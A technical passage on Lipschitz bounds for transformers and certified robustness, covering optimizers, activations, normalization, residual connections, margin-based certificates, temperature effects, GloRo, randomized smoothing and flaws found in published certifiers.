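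$$\|W_{\text{new}}\|-\frac1\lambda\le(1-\lambda\eta)\Big(\|W\|-\frac1\lambda\Big),$$

so a norm that starts below $1/\lambda$ can never rise above it, and one that starts above it shrinks towards it. With $\lambda=0.1$ and $\eta=0.1$, the limit is 10. At a norm of 10, decay removes 0.1 and the update adds at most 0.1. At a norm of 12, decay removes 0.12.

Muon, an optimizer that Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, meets this condition by design. It takes the matrix of averaged gradients, keeps its singular vectors, and sets all its singular values to about 1 before multiplying by the learning rate $\eta$. Every update therefore has a spectral norm of about $\eta$, regardless of the size of the gradients. A strict guarantee must allow for larger updates, because Muon approximates this operation with polynomials that can overshoot. In the larger experiments of Newhouse and colleagues,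 the polynomial could produce singular values of up to 1.145, so they set the soft cap for steps of up to $1.2\,\eta$, which includes a 5% allowance for rounding errors.

AdamW controls individual entries instead. It divides each entry of the averaged gradient by an estimate of that entry's usual size, so a typical update has entries of roughly $\eta$. The spectral norm of a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix whose entries are all $\eta$ or $-\eta$ can be anywhere from about $32\,\eta$ to $1{,}000\,\eta$, depending on how the signs are arranged. In the worst case the equilibrium would be at $1{,}000/\lambda$, which is too high to be useful, and Newhouse and colleagues give no guarantee for AdamW.

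Newhouse and colleagues also found this difference in practice when they trained 1,600 small networks on CIFAR-10 images and 800 small transformers on Shakespeare's text, varying the optimizer and the constraint. Both weight decay and spectral normalization reached a lower loss at a lower Lipschitz bound with Muon than with AdamW. For AdamW, only the spectral hammer gave a competitive trade-off between loss and bound. With Muon on CIFAR-10, only spectral normalization and the two caps came within one percentage point of weight decay's accuracy, and they did so at lower bounds. The hammer did not keep the hidden layer's norm at its target during the 50 passes over the data.

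LipsFormer (Qi et al.) divides each matrix in the feed-forward and convolution layers by its largest singular value, but only before training starts. The norms can grow during training, so the initial bound is not guaranteed to hold for the trained model.

### Activation functions

An activation function acts on each number separately, so its Lipschitz constant is its steepest slope. ReLU has a slope of 0 or 1. GELU multiplies its input by the probability $\Phi(x)$ that a standard normal variable lies below it. Its slope is

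$$\Phi(x)+x\,\varphi(x),$$

where $\varphi$ is the bell curve. This is largest at $x=\sqrt2$, where $\Phi$ is about 0.9214 and $x\varphi(x)$ about 0.2076, which add up to 1.1289. Newhouse and colleagues therefore use GELU divided by 1.1289, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

This correction compounds across layers. If 24 layers in sequence use GELU and a calculation treats its maximum slope as 1, the bound can be too low by a factor of $1.1289^{24}$, about 18. Qi and colleagues list GELU among the functions with constant 1, but give 1.0998 in their appendix. That value comes from a common approximation, $x$ times the sigmoid of $1.702x$, so it is correct only for networks that use this approximation.

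The slope of squared ReLU, $\max(0,x)^2$, is $2x$ for positive inputs, so it has no global bound. The NanoGPT speedrun recipe uses squared ReLU, and Newhouse and colleagues had to replace it in their version.

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so changes in those entries disappear. In a network with strict norm limits, later layers with norm 1 cannot amplify what remains. GroupSort avoids this problem by dividing a layer's outputs into small groups and sorting each group in descending order. With groups of two, $(1,4,-2,3)$ becomes $(4,1,3,-2)$. Sorting only rearranges the numbers, so the vector keeps its length. Two vectors also never move further apart when both are sorted.

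The absolute value function, which has Lipschitz constant 1, shows the difference between ReLU and GroupSort. A ReLU network can compute it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, but the two weight matrices, $(1,-1)^\top$ and $(1,1)$, each have norm $\sqrt2$, so the product bound is 2. With GroupSort, the first layer can output $(x,-x)/\sqrt2$. Sorting turns this into $(|x|,-|x|)/\sqrt2$, and a last layer with weights $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ returns $|x|$. Both matrices have norm 1, so the product bound equals the true constant. Brau and colleagues report that GroupSort networks can approximate any scalar Lipschitz function under suitable norm limits, and that ReLU networks with residual connections can do so too.

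### Gated units

Many recent language models replace the ordinary feed-forward layer with a gated unit. SwiGLU, a common choice, computes

$$\mathrm{swish}(xW_1)\odot(xW_2),\qquad \mathrm{swish}(u)=\frac{u}{1+e^{-u}},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and then applies an output matrix. Swish alone is harmless, with a maximum slope of about 1.1 according to Luo and colleagues. The trouble comes from the multiplication. If the input is a single number and both weights are 1, the output is close to $x^2$ for large positive $x$, so the slope is about 20 at $x=10$ and about 200 at $x=100$.

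A gated unit can be arbitrarily sensitive to its input even when the gate is bounded. Suppose the gate is a sigmoid, which lies between 0 and 1, and the unit computes $\mathrm{sigmoid}(u)\,v$ from two input coordinates $u$ and $v$. The sigmoid's slope at $u=0$ is 1/4, so a small change in $u$ changes the output by about $v/4$ times as much, and $v$ can be arbitrarily large. Attention has the same problem because its weights, which also lie between 0 and 1, multiply value vectors of unlimited length.

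As with attention, a bound exists once the token vectors have length at most $R$. Changing $x$ changes both factors of the product. For a change of length $\delta$, the gate moves by at most $1.1\,\|W_1\|\delta$ and multiplies entries no larger than $\|W_2\|R$, while the other factor moves by at most $\|W_2\|\delta$ and multiplies gate values no larger than $\|W_1\|R$. The total is

$$2.1\,\|W_1\|\,\|W_2\|\,R$$

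times $\delta$. With unit norms, this is 21 at $R=10$, close to the slope of 20 in the example, so the formula is nearly tight. The bound grows in proportion to $R$, whereas the ball bound for dot-product attention grows like $R^2$.

### Normalization and its slope near zero

In its textbook form, layer normalization has a slope of one divided by the standard deviation of the token's entries, so the slope has no upper limit. Qi and colleagues point out that a very large standard deviation makes the slope tiny, which slows training because little gradient passes through.

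Many language models use a simpler version, RMSNorm, which does not subtract the mean and divides by the root mean square. With the usual small constant $\epsilon$ and $d$ coordinates, it computes

$$y=\frac xr,\qquad r=\sqrt{\frac{\|x\|^2}d+\epsilon}.$$

The quotient rule gives the Jacobian

$$J=\frac1r\left(I-\frac{xx^\top}{d\,r^2}\right).$$

A change at right angles to $x$ leaves the divisor $r$ unchanged to first order, so RMSNorm multiplies the change by $1/r$. A change along $x$ alters $r$, and RMSNorm multiplies it by $\epsilon/r^3$, which is never more than $1/r$. The norm of the Jacobian is therefore $1/r$ when the vector has at least two coordinates. This norm is largest at $x=0$, where $r=\sqrt\epsilon$, so the Lipschitz constant is $1/\sqrt\epsilon$, or about 316 for $\epsilon=10^{-5}$. A learned scale after the division multiplies this constant by up to the scale's largest absolute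 entry.

| Root mean square of the token's entries | Slope for $\epsilon=10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 316 |
| 0.01 | 95 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 |

RMSNorm is harmless for tokens of ordinary size and reduces sensitivity for large ones. But a global bound must still use 316 unless something keeps tokens away from zero. In the most common arrangement, each residual connection adds $f(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x))$ to $x$. Even if every $f$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the bound for one connection is 317. A transformer with 24 attention and 24 feed-forward layers has 48 such connections, and multiplying their bounds gives about $10^{120}$.

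LipsFormer uses CenterNorm instead, which subtracts the mean and multiplies by $d/(d-1)$ without dividing by anything that depends on the input. Its Lipschitz constant is $d/(d-1)$, about 1.0013 for 768 coordinates, before any learned scale. Qi and colleagues trained a small LipsFormer on ImageNet with layer normalization, with CenterNorm and with no normalization, all without learning-rate warmup. The version with layer normalization did not converge. The other two did, and the CenterNorm version was 1.3 points more accurate than the one with no normalization.

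Unlike layer normalization, CenterNorm limits only the slope and not the size of its output, so doubling a token's length doubles the length of the output. RMSNorm keeps the root mean square of its output below 1, before the learned scale, but its slope can be in the hundreds. Limits on slope and size are independent, and dot-product attention needs both. Its bound is finite only if its inputs are limited in length, and the layers before it need small slopes so that they don't amplify changes.

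| Operation on a token $x$ | Limits the size? | Largest slope |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm, $\epsilon=10^{-5}$ | yes | 316 |
| CenterNorm | no | $d/(d-1)$ |
| No normalization | no | 1 |
| Shortening only tokens longer than $R$, to length $R$ | yes | 1 |

The operation in the last row is a projection onto a ball, which never moves two points further apart. Unlike RMSNorm, which stretches short vectors, it leaves them unchanged. Without normalization, Newhouse and colleagues limit vector size only at the start, by capping the RMS norm of each token's first vector (its embedding) at 1. After that, only the limits on the weight matrices restrict how fast the vectors can grow.

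### Residual connections

A plain residual connection around a block with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a Lipschitz bound of 2. A block that returns its input unchanged reaches this bound, since $x+x=2x$. For 24 such residual blocks in sequence, the bound is $2^{24}$, about 17 million.

Luo and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz constant of a network without loops is at most the sum, over all paths from input to output, of the product of the Lipschitz constants along each path. A change can go through or around each of the 24 blocks, which gives $2^{24}$ paths. Each path contributes 1, so the bound for the whole network is $2^{24}$.

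A weighted average removes this growth. Newhouse and colleagues adopt a form that Tim Large and colleagues proposed in 2024:

$$\Big(1-\frac1N\Big)x+\frac1N\,\mathrm{block}(x),$$

where $N$ is the number of residual connections. For a block with constant 1, the bound is $1-1/N+1/N=1$ at any depth. In terms of paths, there are still $2^N$ of them, but their weights add up to 1. The price is that each block contributes only a small share of the result. With 24 connections, the path around all the blocks carries 36% of the original input.

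Qi and colleagues keep the full input and reduce only the block, using $x+\alpha f(x)$ with a learned $\alpha$ for each coordinate. If $\alpha=1/N$ and no block has a constant above $\kappa$, the bound for all $N$ connections is

$$\Big(1+\frac\kappa N\Big)^N\le e^\kappa.$$

For $\kappa=1$ this is about 2.7 at any depth, but for $\kappa=10$ it is about 22,000. Training also changes $\alpha$. In the LipsFormer that Newhouse and colleagues trained on text, $\alpha$ started at one divided by the number of connections, and its largest entries reached about 0.5 for attention and 0.15 for feed-forward blocks. With 12 blocks of each kind, all with a Lipschitz constant of 1, those values give a bound of about 690.

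Some residual layers have a constant of exactly 1 without any averaging. One that Brau and colleagues describe computes

$$x-\frac2{\|\theta\|^2}\,\theta^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(\theta x+b).$$

Its Jacobian is $I-\frac2{\|\theta\|^2}\theta^\top D\theta$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. The eigenvalues of $\theta^\top D\theta$ lie between 0 and $\|\theta\|^2$, so those of the Jacobian lie between −1 and 1. Subtracting the block's output works because the block is the gradient of a convex function, as in the gradient-step attention of Furuya and colleagues, which is not true of blocks in general.

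### Combining the layers

Newhouse and colleagues combine these pieces into a bound for a complete transformer. They measure each token by its RMS norm, and each matrix by the largest factor by which it can increase a vector's RMS norm. For a square matrix, this factor equals the spectral norm. For a matrix that maps 768 coordinates to 3,072, the factor is 1 when the spectral norm is 2, and for a matrix that maps them back, it is 1 when the spectral norm is 1/2.

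The calculation makes two passes through the network. The first computes a limit $a$ on the size of the token vectors at each layer, starting at $a=1$ for the embeddings. A feed-forward block multiplies the size by at most the product of its two weight norms divided by 1.1289, since GELU never increases the size of a number. An attention block averages value vectors and scales its output by 1/3, so it multiplies the size by at most one third of the product of its value and output matrix norms. After the residual connection, the new limit is the weighted average of the old limit and the block's limit.

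The second pass follows the Lipschitz bound $L$. If a block has the bound $L_{\text{block}}$, each residual connection turns $L$ into

$$\Big(1-\frac1N\Big)L+\frac1N\,L_{\text{block}}\,L.$$

For a feed-forward block, $L_{\text{block}}$ is the product of its two weight norms. The published algorithm divides this product by 1.1289, apparently by mistake, because GELU divided by 1.1289 has a maximum slope of 1 and the product needs no further correction. This makes the final bound too low by up to a factor of 4.3 over 12 feed-forward blocks. For attention, $L_{\text{block}}$ follows from the bound for division by $d$, using the sizes of the queries, keys and values from the first pass.

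If every matrix has the norm $w$, the formulas become short:

| Block | Largest growth in size | Lipschitz bound of the block |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | $w^2/1.1289$ | $w^2$ |
| Attention | $w^2/3$ | $w^2\max(1,\,w^2a^2)$ |

A small transformer with two attention and two feed-forward blocks has $N=4$. If $w=1$, no vector exceeds size 1, and each block and the whole network have a bound of 1. If $w=2$, the first attention block has a bound of $4\times4=16$, and the residual connection around it multiplies the network's bound by $\frac34+\frac{16}4=4.75$. The other steps work the same way.

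| Connection | Size limit at the input | Bound of the block | Total bound afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1.00 | 16 | 4.75 |
| Feed-forward | 1.08 | 4 | 8.3 |
| Attention | 1.77 | 50 | 111 |
| Feed-forward | 1.92 | 4 | 194 |

Doubling the weight norms raises the bound from 1 to 194. Most of the increase comes from the second attention block. Its bound is three times that of the first, although their weights have the same norms, because its input can be 1.77 times as large and the block's bound grows with the square of the input size.

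This effect compounds in deeper networks. Larger weights let the token vectors grow from block to block, the longer vectors make each attention block steeper than the last, and the blocks' Lipschitz constants multiply. The table compares networks of different depths. The second column assumes each block has a constant of 1, and the last two use the calculation above with $1/N$ adjusted to the depth.

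| Residual connections | Plain addition | Weighted average, $w=1$ | Weighted average, $w=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 1 | 194 |
| 8 | 256 | 1 | 5,400 |
| 24 | 17 million | 1 | 15 million |
| 48 | $3\times10^{14}$ | 1 | 9 billion |

For $w=2$, the weighted average slows the bound's growth but does not stop it at realistic depths. Each block's share shrinks as the number of blocks increases, so the bound would eventually level off, but only near $10^{21}$.

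Larger weights increase the bound far more than additional layers do. For 24 connections, the same calculation gives about $10^{137}$ if every norm is 8 and about $10^{275}$ if every norm is 16. Newhouse and colleagues report bounds of $10^{134}$ and $10^{264}$ for language models trained with weight norms limited to these values by spectral normalization. With a limit of 1 and a factor of 8 on the final logits, they report a bound of 10. They found no principled way to choose the weight limit, the attention scale and the logit factor, so they had to search over them.

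Much of the excess arises in the first pass, which, for a limit of 16, allows the token vectors to reach a size of about $10^{20}$. When Newhouse and colleagues ran the trained model on a batch of 393,000 tokens, no entry in any activation exceeded 160. The calculation cannot use this smaller number because the batch does not prove that larger activations are impossible.

The bound could rely on an enforced limit on the size. If a projection onto a ball kept every token's RMS norm at or below 1 before each block, each attention block with $w=2$ would have a bound of 16 regardless of its position. The total bound for 24 connections would be about 1,400 instead of 15 million. The projection would change the model's output whenever a vector exceeded the limit, so the model would have to be trained with the projection in place.

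## When a bound protects a decision

A classifier's prediction changes only when another logit overtakes the highest one. A Lipschitz bound limits how much the logits can change for a given change in the input. Together with the margin between the two highest logits, it gives a distance the input can move without changing the prediction.

### From margin to certified radius

Let $L$ be a Euclidean Lipschitz bound on the logits, $y$ the predicted class and $j$ any other class. Adding $\delta$ to the input changes the logits by some vector $\Delta$ with $\|\Delta\|\le L\|\delta\|$. The lead of $y$ over $j$ changes by $\Delta_y-\Delta_j$, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

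$$|\Delta_y-\Delta_j|\le\sqrt2\,\|\Delta\|\le\sqrt2\,L\,\|\delta\|.$$

The lead starts at the margin $M$ or more, so it stays positive as long as

$$\|\delta\|<\frac{M}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

The right-hand side is a certified radius. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) used this formula in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* to certify and train image classifiers.

Suppose the logits are 6 and 2 and $L=8$. The smallest change that closes the gap lowers the first logit by 2 and raises the second by 2, a Euclidean distance of 2.83. The input must therefore move at least $2.83/8=0.354$, which matches the formula. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values between 0 and 1, so this radius corresponds to a change of about 1.6 brightness levels out of 255 in every value, or 90 levels in a single value.

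The factor $\sqrt2$ applies to the Euclidean norm. If we instead measure both changes by their largest absolute coordinate, the factor is 2, because each logit can then move by the full $L\|\delta\|$.

Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a version that is often tighter. It replaces $\sqrt2L$ with $L_{\text{sub}}\|w_y-w_j\|$, where $L_{\text{sub}}$ bounds the Lipschitz constant of the network before its last linear layer, and $w_y$ and $w_j$ are the two classes' rows in the last weight matrix. With the rows $(3,4)$ and $(3,3)$, the difference has length 1, while $\sqrt2$ times the spectral norm of the matrix is about 9.3. Most movements of the features raise or lower both logits together, so the certified radius is about nine times larger.

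The certificate guarantees only that the prediction is stable. Brau and colleagues note that certifying correctness would require knowing the true answer when the prediction is made.

### Dividing the logits changes nothing

A small $L$ alone does not show that a decision is robust. Dividing the logits 6 and 2 by 4 reduces the margin from 4 to 1 and $L$ from 8 to 2, so the radius stays at $4/(8\sqrt2) = 1/(2\sqrt2) \approx 0.354$.

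A large margin alone does not guarantee that a decision will survive small changes to the input. Brau and colleagues plotted the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for an ordinary ResNet-56, a convolutional network, and found that it fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. For the same image, a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

An output temperature $T$ applied after training also only divides the logits, so it does not stop any attack. It does make the probabilities less sensitive. Nair's result for softmax implies that they move at most $L/(2T)$ times as far as the input.

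This makes it easy to mistake the effect of temperature for robustness if the certificate uses probabilities instead of logits. The table applies the same formula to logits and to probabilities, for two classes with logits 6 and 2 and $L=8$.

| Output temperature | Top probability | Bound on the probabilities | Radius from probabilities | Radius from logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9997 | 8 | 0.088 | 0.354 |
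| 1 | 0.98 | 4 | 0.170 | 0.354 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.327 | 0.354 |
| 16 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.352 | 0.354 |

All the radii are valid. Those in the fourth column increase with temperature because the probability calculation becomes less conservative, not because a higher temperature protects the classifier. They never exceed the radius calculated from the logits.

Output temperature matters when a system uses the probabilities themselves. A language model that samples its next token would choose the second option 1.8% of the time at $T=1$ and 27% of the time at $T=4$. If the model always takes the top token, temperature has no effect.

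Whether a prediction passes a confidence threshold also depends on the temperature. A system that acts only when the top probability is at least 0.9 needs a logit gap of at least $T\ln 9$, which is 2.2 at $T=1$ and 8.8 at $T=4$. With a gap of 4, it acts at $T=1$ and abstains at $T=4$. At $T=1$ it is certain to keep acting for input changes up to $(4-2.2)/(8\sqrt2)\approx0.16$, less than half the distance within which the predicted class cannot change. Engineers who adjust the temperature to make a model's confidence match its accuracy therefore also change which inputs pass a fixed threshold.

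### Defensive distillation

Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation, in which an engineer trains a network at a high output temperature and then trains a second network, at the same temperature, to reproduce the first one's probabilities. After training, the second network runs at temperature 1. Tsuzuku and colleagues class this method as a defence that masks gradients, and report that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner could still construct adversarial examples for it.

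The change of temperature explains the masking. To give one of two classes a probability of 98% at $T=100$, the network must produce a logit gap of about 390. At $T=1$, the same gap gives the other class a probability of about $10^{-169}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a weighted sum of terms proportional to such probabilities, so it becomes zero too. Attacks that follow the gradient then stall, as they can when attention is saturated. An attacker can avoid the problem by working with the logits directly, or by dividing them by 100 before the softmax.

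### Does training at a higher temperature make a network robust?

Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, reported that training at a high temperature without distillation does improve robustness. They trained a ResNet50 from scratch and fine-tuned a small pretrained vision transformer, at temperatures from 0.1 to 100. They then set the temperature to 1 and attacked the networks by changing each colour value by up to 8 out of 255. The attacks were projected gradient descent (PGD), which increases the loss in 20 small steps, and Carlini and Wagner's attack (C&W). The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent.

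| Training temperature | ResNet50, clean | PGD | C&W | Transformer, clean | PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3 | 0 | 19.2 | 98.3 | 0 | 31.7 |
| 10 | 95.4 | 0.6 | 39.8 | 98.1 | 89.1 | 31.9 |
| 30 | 95.3 | 91.1 | 43.4 | 98.2 | 97.1 | 38.2 |
| 100 | 95.1 | 94.3 | 37.3 | 98.1 | 97.9 | 38.3 |

The ResNet50 trained at temperature 100 is robust on at most 37.3% of the images, although the PGD results alone suggest near-perfect robustness with no drawback. Both attacks had the same limit on the size of the change, and an input is robust only if neither succeeds. The true share may be much lower, since any attack can miss harmful inputs. At temperature 1, for example, C&W left 19.2% of the images correctly classified, while PGD left none.

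Testing a defensively distilled model at temperature 1 should shrink the attack gradients, although Xuan and colleagues argue that it keeps them at full strength. At a training temperature of 10, a two-class probability of 98% corresponds to a logit gap of about 39, which leaves the other class with a probability of about $10^{-17}$ at test time. The gradient is then tiny, but PGD can still use it because it usually follows only the gradient's sign. At a training temperature of 30, the gap is about 117 and the remaining probability about $10^{-51}$, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. This could explain why the ResNet50's accuracy under PGD jumps from 0.6% to 91.1% between these two temperatures.

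Rounding is a conjectured cause here, but Xuan and colleagues attribute the robustness to weak attack gradients with no clear direction. They also show that PGD hardly changed the logits of networks trained at high temperatures, which could happen either because the networks were insensitive or because the attack made no progress. Dividing the logits by the training temperature before computing the attack gradient would distinguish these explanations, because it undoes the softmax saturation without changing any predictions.

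The paper concedes that the networks are not robust to targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong class. It also excludes two well-known attacks, DLR and FAB, because they choose a target themselves. An attacker can also choose a target, so the networks cannot be called robust in general.

Two other results do not depend on attack gradients. The ResNet50's clean accuracy rose by about one point at temperature 10, and its accuracy on naturally corrupted CIFAR-10 images rose from 72.5% to 74.9% at temperature 30, but the transformer showed neither gain.

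Xuan and colleagues also tried a higher temperature in adversarial training, but only for the loss on clean images. At a temperature of 70, accuracy under PGD rose from 42.6% to 49.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 85.7% to 84.3%. They call the experiment preliminary and report results for no other attack. Dividing the logits by 70 also scales down the gradient of the clean-image loss, so part of the gain may come from giving the attacked images more weight.

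### Temperature when the bound is fixed

Training temperature has a different effect if the network's Lipschitz constant $L$ cannot grow. An unconstrained network can offset a higher temperature by enlarging its logits, just as it can offset a higher attention temperature by enlarging its query and key matrices. With $L$ fixed, the network can enlarge its margins only by moving the decision boundary away from the training examples.

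Tsuzuku and colleagues build the desired radius $\varepsilon$ into the loss. During training they add $\sqrt2L\varepsilon$ to every logit except the correct one, so the network has to win by that amount before the loss treats the example as correctly classified. If $\varepsilon$ is extremely large, the best the network can do is to give the same output for every input. Prach and Lampert later added a temperature, which gives the loss that Brau and colleagues describe:

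$$\ell=t\cdot\mathrm{CE}\!\left(\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{F(x)-m\,e_y}{t}\right),\,y\right),\qquad m=\sqrt2\,L\,\varepsilon.$$

Here $y$ is the correct class, $\mathrm{CE}$ is cross-entropy and $m\,e_y$ subtracts the offset $m$ from the correct logit only. With two classes and a lead of $M$ for the correct one, the loss pushes that logit up with the strength

$$\frac1{1+e^{(M-m)/t}}.$$

For $L=1$ and a target radius of 0.141, the offset is 0.2.

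| Current lead $M$ | $t=0.05$ | $t=0.25$ | $t=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (on the decision boundary) | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 (the target) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 (well past the target) | 0.002 | 0.23 | 0.43 |

At a low temperature, training concentrates on the examples that fall short of the target, while at a high temperature, examples that have already passed it still influence training almost as much as those on the boundary. The easy examples then gain larger radii, but the network is less able to fit the hard ones. Brau and colleagues report that a higher temperature improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy further. Some newer losses counter this by reducing the influence of examples with comfortable margins.

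### GloRo's extra class

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) builds the certificate into the network. Its GloRo networks have an extra output that means "not certified". In the Euclidean form of the certificate, this output's logit is the runner-up's logit plus $\sqrt2L\varepsilon$, the most the runner-up can gain on the top class within the radius. The prediction is certified if an ordinary class has the highest logit.

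With logits 6 and 2, $L=8$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$, the extra logit is about 4.3, which is below 6, so the network answers. At $\varepsilon=0.4$ it is about 6.5, so the network abstains. Training uses the usual cross-entropy loss, and the extra class is never the correct label, so enlarging the margin or reducing $L$ can lower the loss. Multiplying all the logits by the same factor can also lower the loss, but the extra logit grows by that factor too, so the network certifies the same inputs.

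A GloRo network uses one global $L$ for all inputs, although a local bound can be smaller. Leino and colleagues proved that, in principle, a network using a global bound can certify any finite set of points that local bounds can. Suppose local bounds certify such a set at radius $\varepsilon$. Any two of these points with different predictions must be more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, so one can draw a boundary halfway between the classes and use the distance to it as the score. This score has slope 1 almost everywhere, so its global bound certifies all the same points. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a network, or that anyone can compute a tight bound on its Lipschitz constant.

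In practice, training for a small computed bound also makes the bound tighter. In a network that Tsuzuku and colleagues trained without a constraint, the computed bound was an estimated 40 times the global Lipschitz constant, while the global constant exceeded the local ones by only 13%. A GloRo network for CIFAR-10 had a computed bound of 15.8, and a search for steep inputs showed that the true constant was at least 11.0, so the bound was at most 44% too high.

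### Randomized smoothing and verification of single inputs

Randomized smoothing certifies a classifier without a bound on its weights or layers, so it can use a transformer with ordinary attention. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the input, runs the network on each and returns the most common answer. If the two most common classes have the probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$ under this noise, the certified radius is

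$$\frac\sigma2\Big(\Psi^{-1}(p_A)-\Psi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where $\Psi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius is 0.64.

Brau and colleagues point out that this is also a Lipschitz certificate. Averaging over the noise makes each $\Psi^{-1}(p)$ Lipschitz in the input, with constant at most $1/\sigma$, however erratic the original network is. The certificate applies to the majority vote, and the original network can still be fragile.

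Because the probabilities are estimated by sampling, the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. Even if 1,000 noisy copies all give the same answer, the largest radius that can be guaranteed with 99.9% confidence is about $2.5\sigma$. With 100,000 copies it is about $3.8\sigma$, so a hundred times the computation increases the radius by about half.

Formal verifiers take one input and one radius, and try to prove that no change within the radius alters the prediction. Exact verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks, which makes it impractical for large ones. Most current verifiers instead compute a region guaranteed to contain every output that inputs within the radius can produce, and return "unknown" if part of that region corresponds to a different prediction.

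For a transformer, such a verifier can carry ranges of values through each layer. If a query lies between 1 and 1.2 and a key between 2 and 2.2, their score lies between 2 and 2.64. These ranges are finite, even though attention has no global bound, because the verifier covers only inputs near the given one. But the ranges don't capture how values vary together. If two scores always rise and fall by the same amount, the attention weights don't change, yet two separate ranges from 2 to 2.64 allow the scores to differ by up to 0.64 in either direction. Such errors build up with depth, and the verifier has to repeat the calculation for every new input.

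Leino and colleagues measured the cost of certifying the CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images, with convolutional networks and 2021 hardware.

| Method | Guarantee | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| GloRo, one global Lipschitz bound | certain | 0.4 |
| BCP, a local Lipschitz bound for each image | certain | 5.8 |
| KW, a region containing all possible outputs | certain | 2,515.6 |
| Randomized smoothing | probabilistic, for the majority vote | 36,845.5 |

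The KW figure comes from a different graphics card, but the differences are still large enough to matter. Smoothing took about 3.7 seconds per image, while GloRo took about 0.00004 seconds. Lipschitz certification is this fast because nearly all the work is in computing $L$, which is done only once. This advantage requires a small $L$, which is hard to achieve with attention. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

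### When the certificate itself is wrong

The certified radius is inversely proportional to $L$, so a value of $L$ that is too low produces false certificates. Power iteration approaches a matrix's true spectral norm from below. For a matrix with singular values 10 and 9, five rounds starting halfway between the two right singular vectors give an estimate of 9.90. In a network with 24 such layers, the product of the estimates is 22% too low, which makes the certified radii 28% too large.

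Leino and colleagues warn that power iteration must run to convergence before anyone relies on the certificates. Tsuzuku and colleagues correct the estimate to give an upper bound that holds with a known probability. The guaranteed probability is only about 20% for a single random start, but it rises quickly when many starts run in parallel.

Gram iteration avoids the problem by approaching the largest singular value from above. It repeatedly replaces a matrix $W$ with $W^\top W$, which squares the singular values each round. It then takes the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and undoes the repeated squaring by taking one further square root per round. The estimate is never too low because the sum includes the square of every singular value, and it gets closer with more rounds because repeated squaring makes the largest one dominate. For the matrix with singular values 10 and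 9, the estimate starts at 13.5 and is 10.0002 after five rounds.

Programming errors can be worse than slow convergence. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three exploitable flaws in the published GloRo certifier:

- To avoid dividing by zero, the code added $10^{-9}$ to a vector's length during power iteration. For layers with very small weights, this made the estimated norm far too low.
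- The code certified any output whose logits were all equal, at every radius, although such an input lies exactly on the decision boundary.
- For extremely small weights, rounding produced a Lipschitz bound of zero, which certifies everything.

Tobler and colleagues exploited the first flaw by training an ordinary network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, then repeatedly halving the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubling those of the last. This leaves the network's function, and hence its robustness, essentially unchanged. But the certifier then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58, although they found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images.

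They then wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose compiler checks proofs about the code. The certifier uses Gram iteration and exact fractions. On a different MNIST network, trained for robustness, it certified 95.74% of the test images at a radius of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the unverified code. Computing the bounds took 17 minutes for this network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network with 1,536 hidden neurons. Each certificate then took about 8 milliseconds. The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, so it cannot check a transformer.

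The proof also assumes that the network computes with exact real numbers, but actual networks round at every step. Rounding introduces tiny jumps into the function, and a function with jumps has no Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) gives counterexamples to certificates from a formally verified certifier that itself uses exact arithmetic. An attacker who controls the weights can obtain false certificates for ordinary test images at standard radii. The paper proposes keeping the Lipschitz bound for the exact network and adding a separate bound on how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere within the radius. This loses relatively few certificates, and measurements before deployment recover many of them.

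## Text inputs and what counts as a small change

The bounds so far limit how far the logits move when the input vectors move. Accidental edits and attacks, however, change a text's characters or words. Even the smallest such edit usually replaces, adds or removes a whole token, so the vectors jump by a fixed distance. A certificate covers such an edit only if its radius is larger than that jump.

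### From a token swap to a bound on the logits

Swapping one token changes one row of the input matrix, so the input moves by the distance $r$ between the old and new embeddings. If $L$ is a Lipschitz bound for the whole network, the logits move by at most $Lr$. By the margin certificate, the prediction stays the same if $\sqrt2\,Lr$ is smaller than the margin. Swapping $k$ tokens moves the input by $\sqrt k\,r$ if each embedding moves by $r$.

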